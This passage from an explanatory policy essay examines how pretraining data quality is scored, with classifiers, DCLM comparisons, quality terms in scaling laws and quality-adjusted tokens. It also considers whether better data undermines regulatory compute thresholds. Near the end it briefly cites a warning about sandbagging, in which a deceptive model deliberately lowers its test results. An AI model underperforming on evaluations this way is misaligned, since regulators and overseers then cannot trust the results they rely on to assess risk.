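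Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 completed filings by the end of June 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 four months later. Another 955 applications had only registered with local offices, a procedure for products that directly use a model somebody else has filed. Their developers presumably don't have to test the original training data again. The notice doesn't give pass rates or the number of rejected filings, so outsiders can't tell whether the data tests have ever kept a service off the market.

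Enforcement has concentrated on harmful outputs and missing filings, which account for most of the penalties reviewed in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of a chat app over vulgar content generated by its virtual characters. The article also describes a national campaign against the misuse of AI, whose first phase targeted unfiled models but also examined how companies managed their training data.

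CSET's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The data tests are particularly hard to verify from outside, since repeating one requires access to the training data, whereas anyone who uses the service can see bad outputs.

Regulators have nevertheless continued to add requirements on content. A December 2025 draft on AI services that imitate human interaction called for datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Reviewers can check a sample of 4,000 items for forbidden content, but it is much harder to decide what percentage of a dataset embodies a culture.

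## Measuring data quality

To find out which data produces capable models, developers score documents automatically and then compare models trained on different selections.

Counting tokens requires only the files and a tokeniser. Measuring how good the files are for training also requires choosing a model, an amount of training and a test, and a different choice can change the result. A source's quality depends on the data it is mixed with, so quality can't be added up like token counts. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) mixed Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources into several web datasets. This raised the test score of a model trained on C4, an older web dataset, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on their own carefully filtered web data from 31.1 to 29.9.

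### How developers clean and score data

Most developers begin with rules. A program extracts the text from each web page, discards pages that look like spam and removes duplicates. When Li and colleagues replaced the ready-made text from the web archive Common Crawl with text from a better extraction program, a small model's score rose from 20.7 to 24.1. Anyone with the files can check the result of a rule, such as the share of duplicate pages, but each rule covers only one component of quality.

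A classifier gives every document a score. The developer chooses a small reference set of text it considers good and trains the classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. It then keeps the documents with the highest scores, for instance the top 10 per cent. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score from an ideal classifier as:

s = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

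The two values of p are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the ordinary web. A document nine times as likely in the reference set as on the ordinary web scores 0.9. It may score this high because it closely resembles the reference set or because it is unlike most of the web.

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset from 2024, came from this kind of scoring. Its developers kept pages that a classifier rated as educational, which reduced the 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb dataset to 1.3 trillion.

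Developers can also use how well a language model predicts a text as a sign of the text's quality. Li and colleagues trained a model with 154 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, then kept the web pages whose text it predicted best. Garbled text is hard to predict, so this method removes a lot of it. But it can also keep a page that repeats one sentence a hundred times, because such a page is very easy to predict.

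All these scores are guesses about what will help a model learn. To check them, researchers have to train models on the selected data.

### A controlled comparison, step by step

Researchers used to compare datasets through models that also differed in design or training compute, so they often could not tell whether the data had made the difference. Li and colleagues kept everything else the same. One of their comparisons went as follows:

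1. They took a random 1.64 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text.
2. They cleaned the text with rules and removed duplicates.
3. They applied seven different filters, each of which produced its own dataset.
4. On each dataset, they trained a new model with 1.4 billion parameters for 28.8 billion tokens, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, with the same design and settings.
5. They gave every model the same tests.

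The core score is an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. If a test offers four answers to each question and a model gets 40 per cent right, it scores (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20 on the new scale. The full score covers 53 tests. These are the results for five of the filters and for the cleaned text without a filter:

| Filter | Core score | Full score |
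|---|---|---|
| None, only cleaning rules | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Keep pages that other pages link to | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Remove pages with similar content | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Ask a language model if the page is helpful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Keep pages that a reference model predicts well | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Simple text classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The best-performing filter was one of the simplest, a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the rest were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data.

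Li and colleagues could not repeat enough runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. The classifier's lead is more convincing because it also did well with larger models. At 6.9 billion parameters, a model trained on its data had a core score of 41.0, compared with 36.9 for RefinedWeb, the best existing dataset in the first round of tests.

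### The choice of test

In the table, asking a language model about each page improved the core score but lowered the full score. These small differences illustrate how the ranking of datasets can depend on the test.

Code and maths provide a clearer example. Li and colleagues filtered for language understanding to produce a dataset called DCLM-Baseline, and models trained on it were less competitive at code and maths. Li and colleagues had to add separate datasets for both to train a model meant to be broadly useful. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would presumably care more about the code than about the high core score.

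Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar effect with reference sets. They further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of several sets. OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, helped most with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web documents, was a better match for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

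### Larger models and more data

The best dataset for a small model is usually among the best for a larger one. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

Small models are less useful for comparing datasets on some tests. *DataDecide* (2025) describes models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. Small models could be used to predict, with little compute, which datasets would give the best results on MMLU, but prediction was difficult at every size for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

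How strictly data should be filtered also depends on scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares filters using more than 500 models, trained with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Larger models needed less aggressive filtering, so a strict filter that works best for a small model may not be the best choice for a large one. The top of the tested range, 10^22 FLOP, is only a thousandth of the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk.

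A strict filter can also leave too little data. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, which was plenty for Li and colleagues. A developer who wanted 36 trillion training tokens would have to either repeat the dataset nine or ten times, with repeated tokens gradually losing value, or accept pages with lower scores. Languages with less text on the web reach this limit much sooner. In the experiments for *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), training runs of 103 billion tokens normally used each token at most twice. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of the Arabic data left so few tokens that the researchers copied them ten times.

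### The choice of classifier

In another comparison, Li and colleagues changed only the examples of good text that the classifier learned from. Each time, they kept the top 10 per cent of documents and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on them.

| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
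| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Wikipedia was a worse guide to useful training data than a Reddit forum, although most people would call it better written. Whether Wikipedia alone or the mixture in the last row does better depends on the test, but the difference on MMLU is weak evidence because the scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

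A classifier that works in one language may fail in another. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that German web text selected with the examples from DCLM-Baseline improved a model. Text selected for educational value, as in FineWeb-Edu, did no better than unfiltered text. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses two classifiers, one from Li and colleagues and one partly trained on documents that a language model had marked as educational.

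A regulator could not interpret an average data quality score of 0.8 without knowing which classifier and reference set produced it. The score would measure only how closely the data resembled the reference set, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that it may not measure that very well. When they used OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on strictly filtered data answered more science questions correctly than a model trained on unfiltered data, but were worse at predicting OpenOrca's text. They conclude that classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages.

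### How to game a quality score

Nait Saada and colleagues also tried using the test itself as the reference set, giving a classifier about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions as examples of good text. Training on the web pages it selected produced better ARC-Easy results than training on those selected with any other reference set, including OpenOrca, which has 3 million documents.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a general method for choosing training data, which ranks web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen benchmarks. A model trained on the DCLM-Baseline dataset would need 2.1 times as much compute to match the results, and one trained on unfiltered data would need 4.7 times as much. The method isn't cheating, and data chosen to match a different set of benchmarks also beat DCLM-Baseline. But a developer that knows which test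 a regulator will use can choose data to do well on it, or to do badly if a high score brings extra duties.

The usual precaution against leaked test questions is to delete them from the training data. When Li and colleagues did this for MMLU, their model's score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions probably don't explain their good results. However, this method doesn't remove pages that merely resemble the test questions.

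### Putting quality into a formula

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/P^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means clean data, and γ is another constant that researchers fit to experiments. In the simplest version, Q is the share of uncorrupted tokens, so a dataset with 10 per cent corrupted tokens has a Q of 0.9. Subramanyam and colleagues took text for translation and ordinary language modelling, corrupted it at seven levels, and found that the loss changed predictably with Q.

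The researchers knew Q because they had corrupted the data themselves. Nobody knows Q for a web crawl, where a typical bad page is uninformative rather than corrupted.

Their second definition covers more kinds of fault. It adds up noise, lack of variety, repetition and synthetic data, each multiplied by a weight, to give a "deficiency" Δ. Quality is then:

Q = e^(−Δ)

Somebody has to choose the weights, and the two definitions can give different results. Suppose a developer merges two independent datasets of equal size, each with a Q of 0.9. Under the first definition, 10 per cent of the tokens are still corrupted, so Q remains 0.9. Under the second, the deficiencies of independent datasets accumulate, so Q falls to 0.81. If a law used the second definition, the merged dataset would count as worse than either original, even though the two were equally good.

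The formula can also convert damaged data into an equivalent amount of clean data, but the result depends on the type of damage. If 10 per cent of the yes-or-no labels in 10 trillion examples are randomly wrong, the exact theory gives an equivalent of 6.4 trillion clean examples. Subramanyam and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the total by Q², which gives 8.1 trillion.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of data quality that needs no benchmark. Dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts the text of B at least as well as a model trained on B for the same number of steps. The definition mostly worked when they made bad data by shuffling the tokens in some documents. It failed when they used a classifier's scores to separate good data from bad, which suggests that the scores capture something closer to style or subject matter than general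 quality. The definition can rank some pairs of datasets, but it doesn't measure how much better one is than the other.

### Quality-adjusted size

A regulator could instead try to express quality as size, by asking how much ordinary data would have had the same effect. Suppose that a developer trains one model on 10 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text and an identical model on 6 trillion filtered tokens, and both get the same score on a general-knowledge test. The filtered data needed 40 per cent fewer tokens, so each filtered token counts as 10/6, or about 1.67, ordinary ones:

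6 trillion × 1.67 ≈ 10 trillion quality-adjusted tokens

Now suppose that the filter removed many pages with equations. On a maths test, the model trained on filtered data does only as well as one trained on 4.5 trillion unfiltered tokens, and the factor drops to 0.75. With 200 billion parameters, the model's actual training compute is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presuming systemic risk. If the threshold used quality-adjusted tokens, the result would depend on the test:

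| Test | Unfiltered tokens needed for the same score | Factor | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 trillion | 1.67 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reading comprehension | 8 trillion | 1.33 | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Maths | 4.5 trillion | 0.75 | 5.4 × 10^24 | No |

These figures are invented, but real datasets behave similarly. Li and colleagues trained identical models with 6.9 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM-Baseline:

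| Dataset and training tokens | Core score | MMLU, per cent correct | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |

On all three measures, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored higher than the one trained on twice as many tokens from FineWeb-Edu, so by these tests one DCLM-Baseline token is worth more than two from FineWeb-Edu. If another doubling of FineWeb-Edu added as many points as the first, one DCLM-Baseline token would be worth about 3.2 FineWeb-Edu tokens on the core score, 2.1 on MMLU and 2.3 on the full score. This is a rough extrapolation, especially for MMLU, where the first model was barely better than guessing. An ordinary token count would miss this difference, even though both datasets had already been filtered for quality.

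A regulator would also need a fixed reference dataset, because "ordinary web text" changes as people and AI systems add to the web. The regulator would have to specify a model size too, since the best filter depends on how large the model is.

Heim and Koessler discuss a broader version of the same idea called effective compute, which is the compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in methods. They consider it promising and compare a future version to GDP per person. For now they advise regulators not to use it, because researchers have not agreed on which performance to measure or when in a model's life to measure it.

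### Better data and compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that better data weakens any rule based on compute. If a developer can remove part of a dataset without making the model worse, training takes fewer operations. As developers get better at this, models below a fixed threshold become as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover. Hooker therefore considers the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

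The experiments with data support the first part of this argument. Li and colleagues trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens of filtered web text, code and maths, using about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues' model had a core score of 57.1, close to Llama's 57.6, although Llama was slightly better on MMLU. Li and colleagues' model is only just above the European Commission's compute threshold for a general-purpose model, while Llama is at seven times the threshold. If targeted data also reduced the compute needed for much larger models by a factor of 4.7, a developer could use about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained on unfiltered data with 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has shown that the reduction holds at that scale, and a developer training near 10^25 FLOP would be unlikely to use unfiltered data anyway.

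Some of Hooker's other evidence is weaker, such as the comparison in which Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. A small model can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on enough tokens, and the two models differ in much more than their data.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the threshold's role as a first filter. The filter can be crude as long as it catches the models that matter most, because regulators would base any safety measures on the closer examination that follows. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Better data doesn't necessarily change the order of the models, because the developers with the most compute can filter their data too,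 and the order stays the same if everyone's data becomes twice as effective.

This reply works well for a rule meant to identify the most advanced models, such as the EU's 10^25 threshold. It works less well for a rule concerned with a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether or not a better model exists, and better data will eventually give that ability to models trained with less compute than any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would rely partly on other rules to cover them.

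### Other ways to take quality into account

Testing the finished model removes the need to measure its data, because any benefit from good data should appear in the results. It also detects improvements from other sources. But small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler also warn of "sandbagging", in which a developer or a deceptive model deliberately lowers the test results. Tests are therefore more useful for examining models that have crossed a compute threshold than as a replacement for the threshold.

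Hooker would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk, including specialised tests for dangers such as biological weapons. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, perhaps with separate rankings for general and biological models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, also recommends moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. (Cohere develops language models itself, and Hooker led its research arm.)

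A percentage threshold would adjust automatically as data improves, but the number of models it covers would depend on how many are reported. If developers report 200 models in a year, the top 5 per cent contains 10. If they report another 800 small ones, it contains 50, even if none of the additional models is dangerous. A developer also couldn't know whether its model was covered until the others had reported theirs.

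A regulator could ask developers to describe how they selected their data. The EU's AI Act already requires their confidential documentation to cover curation, but it doesn't specify how much detail to give. A useful description would include the number of tokens before and after filtering, the classifier's reference set, the share of documents kept, and the results of any controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues report all of this in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat their work. Such a description doesn't provide an overall score, but false statements in it are easier to detect than an inflated score, because an inspector with a sample of the data can run the same filter.

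The regulator could run a comparison itself by training a small standard model on a sample of the developer's data. One of Li and colleagues' training runs, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, used 138 billion tokens and took about 3,700 hours on an H100 chip, or 29 hours on 128 chips. A government could afford that. Getting access to the data would be harder, and the result might not hold for a model many times larger.

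Updating the threshold is simpler, but better data can justify either lowering or raising it. If improvements halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years to cover equally capable models. It would also cover many more developers, including small ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so even an unchanged threshold could strain regulators' capacity to supervise them.

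Heim and Koessler also mention tying the threshold to the model with the most training compute, for instance at a tenth of its total. If the largest training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would suit the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, and the regulator wouldn't have to estimate how much better data had become. But it would have to publish the current figure, because developers often keep their training compute secret. The threshold would also rise with the largest training run, even while better data was making models below it more capable.
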